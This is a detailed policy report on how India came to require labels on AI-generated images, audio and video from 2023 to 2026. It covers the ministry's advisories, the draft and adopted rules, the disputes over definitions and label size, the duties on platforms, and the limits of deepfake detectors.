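# The Indian Government's Case for Mandatory Labels on AI-Generated Content, 2023–2025

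## How labels became the government's answer to deepfakes

On 22 October 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published draft rules that would have required labels on a wide class of content it called "synthetically generated information", meaning content created or altered by computer so that it reasonably appears authentic or true. The government worried most about deepfakes, which are synthetic images, videos or recordings that show a person doing or saying something they did not. MeitY wrote the draft as an amendment to the IT Rules, which were issued in 2021 under the Information Technology Act, 2000 and set the duties of online services. It adopted a revised version on 10 February 2026, which took effect on 20 February. The minister responsible, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had first promised regulation in November 2023, when labels were a minor part of his plan.

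### What the law already required

The IT Rules apply to intermediaries, which section 2(w) of the Act defines as anyone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records for another person, or provides a service relating to those records. The lawyer Arya Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, says they include telecom and internet providers, web hosts, search engines, payment sites, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. Social media services are a subgroup, and those with more than five million registered users in India are "significant social media intermediaries", or large platforms.

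Such companies carry enormous amounts of material that they did not write, and Section 79 of the Act shields them from liability for it. This protection, called safe harbour, applies only if the company performs the duties in the IT Rules, known as due diligence. A company that neglects them loses the protection and can be held liable for a user's post.

Much of what malicious deepfakes do was already prohibited. Under Rule 3, an intermediary must tell users in its terms of service not to post material that impersonates another person, misleads people about its origin, spreads patently false information, invades bodily privacy or breaks any law, among other things. It must also remind them at least once a year that it can remove such material and close their accounts.

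None of these prohibitions depends on how the user made the material. A forged video that impersonates a politician breaks the rule whether a neural network or a film editor produced it. A harmless cartoon is allowed even if it was made with AI. A labelling duty does depend on the method of production, so it covers the AI-made cartoon too.

### The promise of November 2023

In early November 2023, a video circulated showing a person with the face of the actress Rashmika Mandanna entering a lift, according to Gaon Connection's *Union Govt Prepares to Crackdown on Deepfake*. Asia News Network's *New regulation to tackle deepfake soon, platforms to be held accountable* (2023) reports that the film star Amitabh Bachchan drew attention to the video and called for regulation.

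Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke about deepfakes on 17 November, at a gathering for journalists at his party's headquarters. He had seen a video that appeared to show him dancing the garba, a Gujarati folk dance, which he said he had not done since school. Deccan Herald's *Deepfakes can create bigger crisis, warns PM Modi* (2023) reported his remark that people in villages and small towns have no way to check whether online material is authentic. The journalist Aditi Tandon reported that he had asked the makers of ChatGPT to attach warnings about the hazards of AI-generated videos. The Pioneer's *PM sounds alarm on deepfake* quoted him as saying, "Deepfakes should also carry disclosures." This seems to be the earliest call for labels from anyone in the government.

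Six days later, on 23 November, Vaishnaw met representatives of the major social media platforms, companies that make AI tools, the software industry association NASSCOM, and professors of AI. India Education Diary, in *Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Engages Stakeholders on Deepfake Concerns* (2023), carried the ministry's statement. The participants had agreed to work on four areas:

- detection of deepfakes, both before and after users post them
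- prevention of their spread
- quick reporting and redress
- public awareness

Labelling was not one of the four, but Vaishnaw raised it with reporters after the meeting. *India's Plan To Tackle Deepfake* (Rizwan, 2023) reports him as saying that labels and watermarks were indispensable and that all the platforms had accepted both, but that much more remained to be done. Labels therefore entered the IT minister's public statements on the same day as the promise to regulate, as a point already settled with the companies.

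Beyond labels, Vaishnaw mostly wanted detection and liability. He called deepfakes a new threat to democracy and said that both the person who makes and spreads one and the platform that hosts it would be held responsible. The Tribune reported that the plan included financial and criminal penalties. The regulation would cover anything that circulated in India, wherever its maker lived. A reporter asked how this could work on encrypted services such as WhatsApp. According to *IT Ministry To Draft Regulations On Deepfakes, Will Identify Clear Actionable Items* in Outlook Business, Vaishnaw replied that the professors at the meeting no longer thought detection was difficult, and that the platforms believed they could do it within existing privacy norms. If that had been right, labels would have mattered less, since platforms could have found the fakes without their makers' help.

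He also said that not all synthetic content is harmful, and gave the example of a person who uses AI to improve a photograph. But he said the regulations would give users a right to know "what is natural and what is not natural", which is an argument for labelling all synthetic content, including the improved photograph. These remarks bear on what the ministry later wrote, because anyone drafting the rules would have had to choose between exempting harmless content and labelling everything synthetic.

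"We will start drafting regulation today itself," Vaishnaw said in the agency report that appeared as Udayavani's *New regulation to tackle deepfakes soon; Vaishnaw meets social media platforms* (2023). Rizwan understood him to mean draft regulations within ten days, but the ministry's own statement set that deadline only for a list of "actionable items" and gave no date for drafting. By the end of the month he sounded less settled on new rules. In an interview summarised in Storyboard18's *Deepfakes pose a big threat to democracy and social institutions* (2023), he said that the government was "open to every possible solution" and would consider whether it needed new rules or could adjust the old ones. By this account, platforms already faced a deadline of days to take deepfakes down or risk losing their safe harbour.

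### The advisories

On 26 December 2023, the ministry next sent intermediaries an advisory, a letter that tells them what it expects without amending the rules. According to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms*, the advisory restated existing duties. Platforms should tell users plainly what the IT Rules prohibit, make "reasonable efforts" to keep it off their services, and develop tools to find and remove deepfakes. JURIST listed no labelling duty and noted that no draft regulation had appeared. The government said it would amend the IT Rules "if and when required". In February 2024 it told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, that an intermediary that failed to follow the due diligence described in the advisory would breach the Rules.

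Labels appeared in an official text on 1 March 2024, when MeitY issued an advisory to intermediaries. Udayavani traced the advisory to a row over how Google's AI had answered questions about Modi, which had little to do with faked videos. Its most controversial clause told companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. In a separate clause on synthetic media, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) advised any intermediary whose tools could produce text, audio or video usable as misinformation or a deepfake to ensure that the output was "labeled or embedded with a permanent unique metadata or identifier". Metadata is information stored with or inside a file, such as a record of the tool that made it.

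The "or" in that phrase matters. A company could have complied with hidden metadata alone, and a viewer would have seen nothing.

The identifier required by the clause had to show that the intermediary's tools had made the item, or else identify the user of the software, the intermediary, and the "creator or first originator" of the deepfake. This made it as much a way to help the police find a deepfake's creator as to tell audiences that the content was synthetic. It would have marked satirical videos as well as fraudulent ones. The ministry wanted immediate compliance and a status report within 15 days, and warned of prosecution.

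The government retreated within two weeks. On 4 March Vaishnaw said that the advisory was not binding and concerned only large platforms, and on 15 March the ministry replaced it. AZB & Partners compared the two texts in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) and found that the new one dropped the permission requirement and the status report but kept the clause on labels and identifiers, though its identification requirement was narrower. The identifier had to show that the intermediary's tools had made the item. The metadata had to identify a user only if that user changed the item, in which case it had to "enable identification of such user or computer resource", in the wording that Udayavani quoted.

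The labelling rule began as a clause in a March 2024 advisory that the ministry had written in haste about a different subject. The October 2025 draft kept the clause's wording, "permanent unique metadata or identifier", almost unchanged, but added that the mark must be visible or audible and left out the identification of users.

Lawyers had already identified many of its flaws. AZB & Partners pointed out that the ministry had not named an accepted form of label or watermark, and that existing watermarks are easy to remove. Tripathy found the term "synthetic information" unclear, expected tagging to be slow and expensive, and noted that WhatsApp had struggled to identify where messages originated.

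AZB & Partners thought the revised advisory was not binding, because the ministry had not issued it under a specific provision of the Act. Tripathy agreed that it might not be binding by itself, but warned that a company that ignored it could still breach the underlying due diligence duties. That warning applies to misinformation, which Rule 3 already covered, but not to labels, which no rule required. To make labels mandatory, the ministry had to amend the Rules.

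### Nineteen more months

The ministry did not do so until October 2025, partly because officials were working on a larger law, a Digital India Act that would cover AI. AZB & Partners expected a public draft in July 2024, and the ministry had indicated that it might amend the IT Rules if the Act took longer. Meanwhile, the ministry had a group, formed in September 2023, to advise on an Indian framework for AI regulation. A subcommittee formed that November had six weeks to write a first draft of governance guidelines.

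Chaitanya Rohilla, a lawyer, petitioned the Delhi High Court in 2023 over deepfakes and unregulated AI. Rajat Sharma, the chairman of the India TV news channel, followed with a petition in 2024, asking the court to block public access to apps that make deepfakes. The court's order of 21 November 2024, in *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024), reproduces the relevant part of a status report that MeitY submitted almost exactly a year after Vaishnaw promised to start drafting. The ministry listed three committees and two research projects, one of them a detector for fake speech with a budget of about 4.8 million rupees. The subcommittee and the advisory group had both reported, and the government was still examining the result. The passage mentions no draft regulation on deepfakes.

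MeitY had created the third committee, on deepfakes, just one day earlier, on 20 November, with nine places for officials, a cybercrime agency, technical institutes, an industry body and a lawyer. The judges gave the ministry a week to name the members. They told the committee to study foreign law, including the European Union's, to hear platforms, telecom companies, victims and sites that offer deepfakes, and to report within three months if possible.

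This committee put mandatory labels on the ministry's agenda again. ThePrint's *AI-driven scams & deepfakes targeting women on the rise* (2025) reports that the minutes of the committee's first meeting, in December 2024, list "mandatory labelling of deepfakes" among the focus areas, with watermarking among the technical ones. At a second meeting in January 2025, Meta told the members that sophisticated actors can easily remove watermarks and labels. The ministry also conceded in its March 2025 report that "deepfake" had no fixed definition and that fake audio tends to be hard to detect. Sixteen months earlier, the minister had relayed the professors' view that detection was no longer difficult. Lost confidence in detection may be the best single explanation for the turn to labels, but this is an inference from the order of the documents, and no official has said so.

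The ministry asked for three more months for the committee to finish its report, according to The Week's *Deepfakes Delhi HC grants panel 3 months for comprehensive report* (2025). The judges said they expected the report by 21 July, according to Storyboard18's *Delhi HC grants MeitY panel 3 months for detailed report on deepfake*. In May 2025 the High Court closed a petition by the broadcaster TV Today and told it to take its suggestions to the committee, as LiveLaw's *Delhi High Court Closes TV Today's Plea Against Misuse Of Deepfake* (2025) recorded. The Supreme Court of India (2025) sent a parallel petitioner back to the Delhi case. The courts pressed the ministry to finish its deliberations but did not order it to require labels, and the minutes listed labelling as a focus area, not as a recommendation.

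In a report on cybercrime presented on 20 August 2025, Parliament's Standing Committee on Home Affairs suggested a framework to mandate watermarks on all content, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. The members also wanted uniform technical standards for recording where media comes from, according to *Parliamentary Panel's Recommendations on Cybercrime*, a note by the law firm Fox Mandal. The watermark proposal goes well beyond AI because it would apply to genuine photographs as well as fakes. Such recommendations do not bind the government, though ministries must normally answer them.

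A second panel, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, was more cautious. Its *Review of Mechanism to Curb Fake News* (2025), which went to the Speaker on 4 October, asked ministries only to explore the feasibility of mandatory labels on AI-generated content and of licences for people who create it. Among the committee's witnesses, Hindustan Times and TV Today wanted compulsory labels, while Network18 preferred voluntary action by platforms. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, which Vaishnaw also heads, favoured self-regulation and wanted to consult platforms and broadcasters on whether labels were practical before anyone made them mandatory.

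A witness for the news broadcasters' association gave the most vivid testimony. Fraudsters had used AI to show him selling diabetes medicine. Experts he hired traced most of the videos to Guatemala, and he said only two or three of every 15 or 20 fakes were taken down. His evidence strongly supports faster removal, but it offers less support for labels, because fraudsters abroad have every reason to leave them off.

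MeitY published its draft nearly 23 months after the promise to begin drafting. The draft came 18 days after that report reached the Speaker, too soon for the feasibility study the panel had in mind. The two reports made labels easier for the ministry to defend politically, but the draft's wording was already more than a year old. The draft would have required labels and identifiers, and users of large platforms would have had to declare whether their uploads were synthetic. The ministry set a deadline of 6 November for public comments, then extended it to 13 November.

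Vaishnaw defended the plan while answering questions in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, on 3 December 2025. The fake-news report had reached the House the day before, and he thanked the committee for it. The Wire's *Fake news a threat to democracy* quoted him as saying, "Fake news is a threat to our democracy today," and he asked for strict action against AI-generated deepfakes. *IT Minister Vaishnaw Warns Deepfakes Threaten Democracy*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that he cited the draft alongside a rule already in force, which requires platforms to remove unlawful content within 36 hours of a court order or a formal notice from a senior official. He also spoke of a delicate balance between free speech and the protection of democracy. The Wire noted that the government gave no figures for action taken against fake news on social media or private news channels, so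 members did not learn how well the existing rules had worked.

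## What the draft would have labelled, and how

The draft's definition of synthetically generated information determined what needed a label. A new rule 3(3) set out what the label had to look like and which companies had to attach it. Both drew heavy criticism in the November 2025 consultation, and MeitY changed both before adopting the rules in February 2026.

### The definition

Rule 2(1)(wa) of the draft, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), used the word "information" without limiting it to pictures or sound. The parent Act defines information to include text, so on a plain reading the draft also covered writing.

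To count as synthetic, information had to be "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource". This condition did not mention AI or set a minimum amount of change, so almost any file edited on a phone or laptop would have met it, including a photograph that had only been brightened.

The only real limit, which came at the end, was that the item had to be one that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The test depended only on appearance, not on the maker's intent, the risk of harm or whether the edit had changed the item's meaning.

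A video in which software has put a politician's face on an actor giving a speech plainly meets the definition. So does a colour-corrected photograph of a real wedding, because software has altered it and it appears authentic. An obvious cartoon should fall outside the definition, since nobody would mistake it for a recording, but the words "or true" leave some doubt. An animated diagram of the heart, for example, appears true if it is accurate, although nobody would think it was footage. By the same reasoning, an AI-written article would need a label if it read as factual, and Mondaq's *AI and Accountability* agrees that text alone could have qualified.

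The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI, told the ministry that the definition also covered cropping, resizing, video compression and text summaries (BSA, 2025). Tattle (2025), an Indian civic technology group, added spell-checked writing and remixed music, and expected most online content to need a label. The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), which spoke for social media companies, also complained that the draft covered harmless edits, according to TelecomLive's *IAMAI flags ‘overreach’ risk in draft AI labelling rules*. The association called the draft "unimplementable", according to Aryan's *AI content norms unimplementable*.

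WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, proposed replacement wording in its submission of 6 November. Its version would have covered content only if automated processes had materially influenced its form or meaning and the result was intended, or reasonably likely, to mislead people about its origin. It would also have exempted translation, captions, restoration and assisted editing, as well as satire, art, journalism, teaching and research that made their context clear. The wedding photograph would not have needed a label under this wording, but the rule would have been harder to apply, because a toolmaker has to attach the label when the user makes the file and usually cannot know then what the user intends.

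MeitY addressed much of this criticism in the definition it adopted. The definition, quoted in Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), covers only "audio, visual or audio-visual information" that appears real, authentic or true. The content must also depict a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

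The February 2026 rules also exempt routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction, noise reduction and compression, if it does not materially alter or misrepresent the substance of the original. A second exemption covers good-faith work on documents, presentations, and teaching and research materials, as long as the result is not a false document. The third covers changes made solely for purposes such as accessibility, translation or searchability. The ministry's FAQs, published a day after the rules, confirmed the exemptions for educational material and technical changes, according to ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* (2026).

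The wedding photograph and the cartoon therefore need no label now. A realistic AI picture of an empty beach may not need one either, because it shows neither a person nor an event. A lifelike AI reconstruction of a real accident would need a label even if every detail were correct, because the rule does not require the content to be false. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Summary Note* (2026), which welcomed the clearer definition, implied such a requirement when it paraphrased the definition as covering material that looks real "despite the falsehood".

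The February 2026 rules still cover the face-swapped speech, but a label may no longer make it acceptable. They separate synthetic content that needs a label from content that tools must not produce at all, and the prohibited class includes deceptive misrepresentation of a real person's identity, voice or statements. Rule 3(3) of the draft would have required the company only to label the speech.

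MeitY did not adopt every suggestion. The exemptions do not mention satire or journalism, and Nishith Desai Associates expect disputes over satire and re-enactments because people differ on what they would mistake for reality. WITNESS also wanted MeitY to delete rule 2(1A), under which "information" used for unlawful acts includes synthetic information. It feared that platforms would remove any AI-assisted content to avoid liability. MeitY kept the rule, but the narrower definition reduces that risk. The rule probably adds little, because forged material was already unlawful however it was made.

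### Written text

Law firms disagree about whether the adopted rules cover text. Freshfields says that AI-generated text falls outside the definition. JSA (2026) says only that such text "may not" fall within the definition, unless it creates a false document or false electronic record. Mondaq's *Regulation of AI-Generated/Deepfake Content and Synthetically Generated Information (SGI) in India* describes the underlying category as "any content" that people create or alter with a computer.

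Freshfields is right. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, on a public information portal, reproduces the definition, whose opening words limit it to audio, visual or audio-visual information, so it does not cover an article. JSA's exception seems to come from the exemption for documents, which does not protect false ones. That condition narrows the exemption, but it cannot widen the definition. An image of a forged certificate can fall within the definition because it is visual, and the ministry's FAQs treat fake certificates as unlawful synthetic content.

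MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published in the Gazette on 26 February, corrected references to the criminal codes in the English text but did not change the definition. Nishith Desai Associates add that the FAQs expressly exclude pure text. An AI-written article therefore needs no label, although it can still break other laws. A published recording of the article in a realistic cloned voice would need a label because of the voice.

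### The 10% label

Rule 3(3) of the draft applied to any intermediary offering a computer resource that "may enable, permit, or facilitate" the making of synthetic information. This would have included photo editors as well as image generators. The intermediary would have had to put a prominent mark on everything synthetic made with its tool. On visual content, the mark had to cover at least 10% of "the surface area of the visual display". On audio, it had to be audible "during the initial ten percent of its duration".

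In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the label would have taken up 207,360 of the 2,073,600 pixels, or one-tenth. It could have been a band 108 pixels high across the full width, or a square in one corner with sides of about 455 pixels, more than two-fifths of the image's height.

Such a label is hard to miss, but if it were a band along the bottom edge, anyone could crop it out and keep 90% of the image. A square in the middle would be harder to crop out, but it would spoil the picture for honest users too.

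The draft would have required a notice "during" the first tenth of an audio recording. If the notice had to fill that whole tenth, a 60-second clip would have carried 6 seconds of notice and a 90-minute podcast 9 minutes. If it only had to appear somewhere in that tenth, one short sentence would have been enough. Either way, an excerpt that started after the first tenth would have carried no notice, which is a serious weakness because people often share short excerpts of long recordings.

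The draft also required a label to cover a set share of the area in visual content and to last for a set share of the running time in audio, but it did not specify how long a label had to stay on screen in a video.

Two days after MeitY published the draft, the Election Commission of India set the same labelling thresholds for political campaigns. Its advisory, quoted by Lokmat Times, required parties and candidates to label synthetic images, audio and video, with the label covering at least 10% of the visible area or the first 10% of an audio clip. Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* reports that the Commission relied on its own powers under Article 324 of the Constitution. The timing and the matching numbers suggest that the Commission took its thresholds from the draft.

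The Commission put the labelling duty on campaigners using the content, whereas MeitY put it on the companies that supply the tools. According to NDTV's *Poll Body Directs Parties To Declare AI-Generated, Synthetic Content*, campaigns also had to name the responsible entity in the metadata or caption and keep internal records of who made each item. A party can do this fairly easily because it knows what it has commissioned, but the maker of a photo editor would have had to apply the 10% label to every qualifying picture its software processed.

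WITNESS called the 10% overlay impractical and inaccessible, and noted that the European Union's AI Act sets no minimum size for a label. It accepted that people should see or hear a disclosure, but preferred icons or short notices suited to the context. BSA opposed mandatory visible labels of any size, arguing that basic editing tools can remove them and that they would make Indian works less attractive than foreign ones. BABL AI's *India’s Tech Industry Urges MeitY to Adopt Flexible Rules* reports that NASSCOM, which represents IT companies, thought the cost of uniform requirements would weigh most on startups and small businesses.

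The ministry dropped the percentage, a change that Mondaq's *India's New Law Governing Synthetic Media* attributes to commenters' concerns. The February 2026 rules require a label with "prominent visibility", one that is "easily noticeable and adequately perceivable", or a prominent spoken disclosure at the start of an audio clip. Companies can now choose a sensible size, but they no longer have a number to check their labels against. As under the draft, an excerpt from the middle of an audio clip would lack the disclosure.

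In a letter of 27 March, BSA (2026) asked MeitY to review the rules within three to five months and again argued against visible watermarks. On 21 April the ministry instead proposed replacing "prominent visibility" with "continuous and clearly visible display" for the whole length of the content, as ThePrint reported in *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026). A notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. Any excerpt from a labelled video would also carry the label, but cropping could still remove it.

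MeitY added the proposal to a package of amendments it had published on 30 March, and extended the comment deadline to 7 May. Another part of the package would make compliance with the ministry's advisories a condition of safe harbour, which would give future advisories the legal force that the March 2024 labelling clause lacked. A third part would extend oversight of digital news to ordinary users who post about current affairs. The Editors Guild of India and the DIGIPUB News India Foundation demanded "unconditional withdrawal" of the amendments because of the threat to press freedom, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. This dispute has little to do with labels, but it could stall the continuous label.

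IAPP described the stricter standard as if it already applied, but the ministry's notice presented it as a draft, and it was apparently still pending in August 2026. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for IT, mentioned "clear labelling" but not continuous display when he described the labelling duties in Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

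### The identifier

The draft required companies to ensure that an item was "prominently labelled or embedded with a permanent unique metadata or identifier", but the same sentence required the label, metadata or identifier to be visible or audible. BSA pointed out that viewers do not see metadata, so companies could not have used it as an alternative to a label. A company could have printed a serial number or a scannable code on the image, but that would also have been a visible label. The contradiction probably arose when MeitY added the visibility requirement to wording taken from its March 2024 advisories.

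The mark also had to show that the item came from the company's own tool, but not who had used the tool. An investigator with a fraudulent video might learn which app had produced it, but would then have to ask the company which customer was responsible. Whether the company could answer depended on the meaning of "unique", which the draft did not define. The company could match a number to an account if every file had its own number, but not if all files from one app shared the same one.

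WITNESS thought trackable identifiers could endanger privacy. It proposed that provenance data, which records where a file came from and how it has changed, should describe the tools and process used but reveal nothing personal without the user's informed consent. The adopted rules, like the draft, require the identifier to point to the company's computer resource. Separately, they require companies to warn users that the company may tell the victim of prohibited content who made it.

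WITNESS and BSA wanted the ministry to rely on open standards, especially the one from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A primer attached to BSA's 2026 letter explains how it works. A tool records how it created or edited a file, puts the record into a "content credential" and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check whether the file or the record has changed. The tool can store the credential in the file or in a separate database, linked to the image by an invisible watermark.

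The separate copy matters because metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot, for example, creates a new file without the original's metadata. A watermark in the pixels can survive this, which is why BSA recommended using several methods together. Its complaint that people can easily remove visible labels is fair, but they can easily remove plain metadata too. Tattle added that companies have been slow to adopt C2PA, and the credential doesn't help viewers whose apps don't read it.

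The draft forbade the toolmaker to "enable the modification, suppression or removal" of the mark. Taken literally, this would have been a problem for any editing software with a crop tool, since cropping can remove a mark. It would also have done little to stop a determined user, who could remove the mark with another company's program. BSA feared that developers of AI models would have to police every business that built on their products, and asked the ministry to delete the prohibition.

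MeitY kept the metadata requirement but softened it. Under the February 2026 rules, companies must attach permanent metadata or another technical marker only where technically feasible, and they may choose the method. The requirement for a visible or audible label has no such exception. This resolves the contradiction in the draft, since the label now informs the audience while the metadata records the tool. How much the metadata will achieve depends on what counts as feasible, and a company with an old or cheap product has a reason to interpret "feasible" narrowly.

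### Which companies the duty binds

All these duties fall on intermediaries, and it is not clear that every AI tool is one. The Act's definition fits a video site that stores other people's uploads better than it fits a chatbot that generates a picture on request. WITNESS thought the reliance on intermediaries was a basic flaw in the ministry's approach. Its director, Sam Gregory, said, "We cannot regulate AI by only regulating intermediaries." The organisation wanted a separate AI law that divided the duties among the developers and deployers of AI systems and the platforms that carry the results. BSA also wanted to separate these roles, and argued that the duty should fall on the company that builds the application because the developer of the underlying model cannot mark what other companies' products generate.

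The ministry extended the duty to more intermediaries, but not to anyone else. The draft's rule 3(3) covered only intermediaries whose tools could make or alter synthetic content. According to Nishith Desai Associates, the adopted version also covers those that enable people to publish or share such content, which could include messaging and cloud storage services.

A member of the Lok Sabha asked the government whether generative AI systems, including chatbots, count as intermediaries. In a written reply of 29 July 2026, reported by the news agency ANI in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), Prasada said that this depends on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law. The member also asked whether the government would issue guidelines to distinguish systems that give access to other people's content from those that generate their own. Prasada did not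 commit to issuing any.

This leaves a gap where the labelling duty matters most. Intermediaries that ignore the rules lose safe harbour. If a court decided that an image generator was the author of its pictures rather than an intermediary, the company would have no safe harbour to lose and no duty to label under rule 3(3). It could be liable for harmful pictures but could leave harmless ones unlabelled. The rule may be even less likely to apply to a person who runs a downloaded model on a home computer, since no company need store or transmit anything when the picture is made.

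## What large platforms would have had to do

Rule 4(1A) of the draft would have applied only to large platforms, such as YouTube and Instagram. They would have had to ask users whether their uploads were synthetic, check the answers and label anything that turned out to be synthetic. The rule would have covered uploads however they were made, including recordings made with software on a home computer.

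### One video from upload to publication

Suppose a user posts a cricket video on a large platform, with commentary in a famous actor's cloned voice. Under MeitY's draft, the platform would first have had to make the user declare whether the video was synthetic. It would then have had to check the declaration with "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", taking account of the file's nature, format and source. For example, it might have looked for metadata left by the cloning tool, or run the soundtrack through software that estimates whether AI produced a recording.

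Either the declaration or the check could trigger a label. If the user admitted that the voice was a clone, the video would have needed a label even if the detector missed it. If the user lied and the detector missed the clone, the video would have appeared unlabelled, and people who make deceptive fakes are the most likely to lie.

The platform's label only had to be clear and prominent, so a line of text directly under the video might have been enough. Many summaries gave this label a minimum size of 10%, but that figure appears only in rule 3(3), which covered the companies that supply the tools. A platform that offered its own voice-cloning feature would also have been a toolmaker, so the 10% rule would have applied to whatever users made with that feature.

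The draft required platforms to do all this before "display, uploading, or publication". Taken literally, this means a check would have to run on the user's phone, because the platform does not have the file before it is uploaded. That would be a serious intrusion on an encrypted service, and WITNESS asked MeitY for strong safeguards for encrypted communications. Deepfake Watch reported that the draft did not cover private and unpublished material, but the text of rule 4(1A) contains no such exception. In its account of the adopted rule, MeitY places the check "prior to publication", which a platform can do on its servers.

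The draft also applied to "any information", so platforms would have had to ask users whether each written comment was AI-generated. The February 2026 definition leaves out text, so platforms now have to ask only about pictures, sound and video.

### What a platform risked

Under the draft, a platform that "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic content that broke the rules would have failed in its due diligence and put its safe harbour at risk. The case against a platform would be easy to make if its detector flagged a cloned voice in a video and it published the video unlabelled anyway, but if the detector missed the clone and nobody complained, the platform would not have known about it.

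An Explanation attached to the rule was stricter. It made platforms responsible both for taking reasonable and proportionate measures and for ensuring that "no synthetically generated information is published without such declaration or label". The platform that missed the clone would have met the first requirement but not the second. The "knowingly" clause described one way to fail in due diligence without ruling out others, so a court could have found a breach even if the platform had acted unknowingly.

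The platform would have had the better argument. A duty to use reasonable measures makes little sense if every miss is a breach, and the Explanation's stated purpose was only to remove doubts. The Explanation also referred to a "declaration or label", and a video with a false declaration still has a declaration. But no company would want to risk its safe harbour on that reading. SCC Online (2026) and Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) both describe the adopted rules as containing the "knowingly" test and the Explanation, so the conflict between them remains.

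The draft also changed how a platform comes to "know" something. The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026) explains that lawyers often take the leading case on this, the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, to mean that a platform's duties begin mainly when a court or the government tells it to act. A column in ThePrint argued that the draft diluted this standard, because a platform could now lose its immunity based on knowledge from a user's complaint or its own detector. That is a fair reading, although *Shreya Singhal* concerned removal and a detector's flag under rule 4(1A) led only to a label.

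A label would not have protected unlawful content. Rule 2(1A) applied existing provisions on unlawful information to synthetic content, specifically the list of things users may not post, the duty to obey removal orders, the power to trace the first sender of a message, and the rule on automated tools. If a video using the actor's cloned voice defamed somebody, a court could have ordered the platform to remove it even if it was labelled.

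Another clause in the draft protected platforms that removed content. Section 79 was written for companies that passively carry other people's material, so a company that chooses what to take down might seem to fall outside it. The clause said that removing prohibited material, after a complaint or as part of "reasonable efforts", would not breach Section 79's conditions. ThePrint's column predicted that platforms would purge content whatever its merits, since only removal was safe. WITNESS wanted the protection limited to removals made in good faith after a verified complaint, with notice to the user and an appeal where feasible. MeitY kept the protection without those limits and expressly extended it to removal by automated tools.

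### How well the check could work

The rule set no minimum accuracy for the check, but even a small error rate can mislabel many genuine videos. Suppose users upload one million videos, 5% of them synthetic, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both synthetic and genuine videos. It would correctly flag 47,500 synthetic videos and wrongly flag 47,500 genuine ones.

It would correctly flag 47,500 of the 50,000 synthetic videos. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the 950,000 genuine ones, which is another 47,500, so half of all flags would be false.

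The result depends on the assumptions. If only 1% of uploads were synthetic, the same detector would produce 9,500 correct flags and 49,500 false ones. If the synthetic share stayed at 5% but the detector were 99% accurate, it would produce 49,500 correct flags and 9,500 false ones. At that 5% share, a detector that caught 47,500 fakes could wrongly flag no more than about one genuine video in 180 if nine in ten of its flags were to be correct.

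Honest declarations would increase the share of the detector's flags that are false. If half of the people who posted synthetic videos declared them, the platform could label those 25,000 videos without a detector. Among the remaining uploads, the detector would correctly flag 23,750 synthetic videos and wrongly flag 47,500 genuine ones, so two out of three flags would be false.

A platform would not have had to label everything a detector flagged. The draft required a label where verification "confirms" that content is synthetic, and a company could reasonably argue that a single detector's result is not confirmation. It could raise the threshold or require a second test, though it would then miss more fakes. But under the liability clause, a company might lose its safe harbour for missing a deepfake. That is a greater risk than annoying a user with a false label, so a cautious company would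 probably accept many false labels.

WITNESS analyses suspected fakes through its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force and runs TRIED, a benchmark for detection tools. Its *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) reports that current tools give inconsistent results across file types and contexts, with "significant false-positive and false-negative rates". The paper gives no figures for those rates, so it supports doubt about detectors but can't be used to estimate how many of a platform's labels would be wrong.

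The government also had reasons for doubt. In its March 2025 report to the Delhi High Court, the ministry conceded that fake audio tends to be hard to detect, which is a problem for anyone checking the cricket video. According to the news agency IANS, the minister Jitin Prasada was still listing detection projects at Indian institutes of technology in August 2026, including one to detect fake voices in real time. Continued research is a reason to question a rule that already relies on detection tools, though it does not prove that the existing ones fail.

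Even an accurate detector might flag uses of AI that the February 2026 definition exempts, such as good-faith noise reduction. WITNESS had warned in November 2025 that detection tools cannot show how or why somebody used AI. Tech Policy Press' *India bets on AI detection* gives the example of an authentic photograph of a protest in Tehran that somebody had put through an editing tool. People then used detection results against the protesters.

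A platform could also check an upload by reading a record attached by the tool that made it, and would not need a detector if it could trust that record. But WITNESS notes that the adopted rules don't require a common format or a cryptographic signature, so one company's platform may be unable to read another's metadata or tell whether somebody has altered it. WITNESS wanted AI developers to create these records and platforms only to preserve and display them. It says the rules place no matching duty on developers, which is true except for those that count as intermediaries, who are bound by rule 3(3).

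### Objections and replies

The most basic complaint was that a platform cannot verify every declaration without inspecting every upload. WITNESS thought such inspection risked mass surveillance and the removal of lawful material. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, warned of censorship and privacy violations, according to CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India’s draft information technology amendment rules, 2025*. MeitY's main concession was to ask for "reasonable and appropriate" measures suited to the file. This limits how thorough the inspection must be, but the platform still has to inspect every upload.

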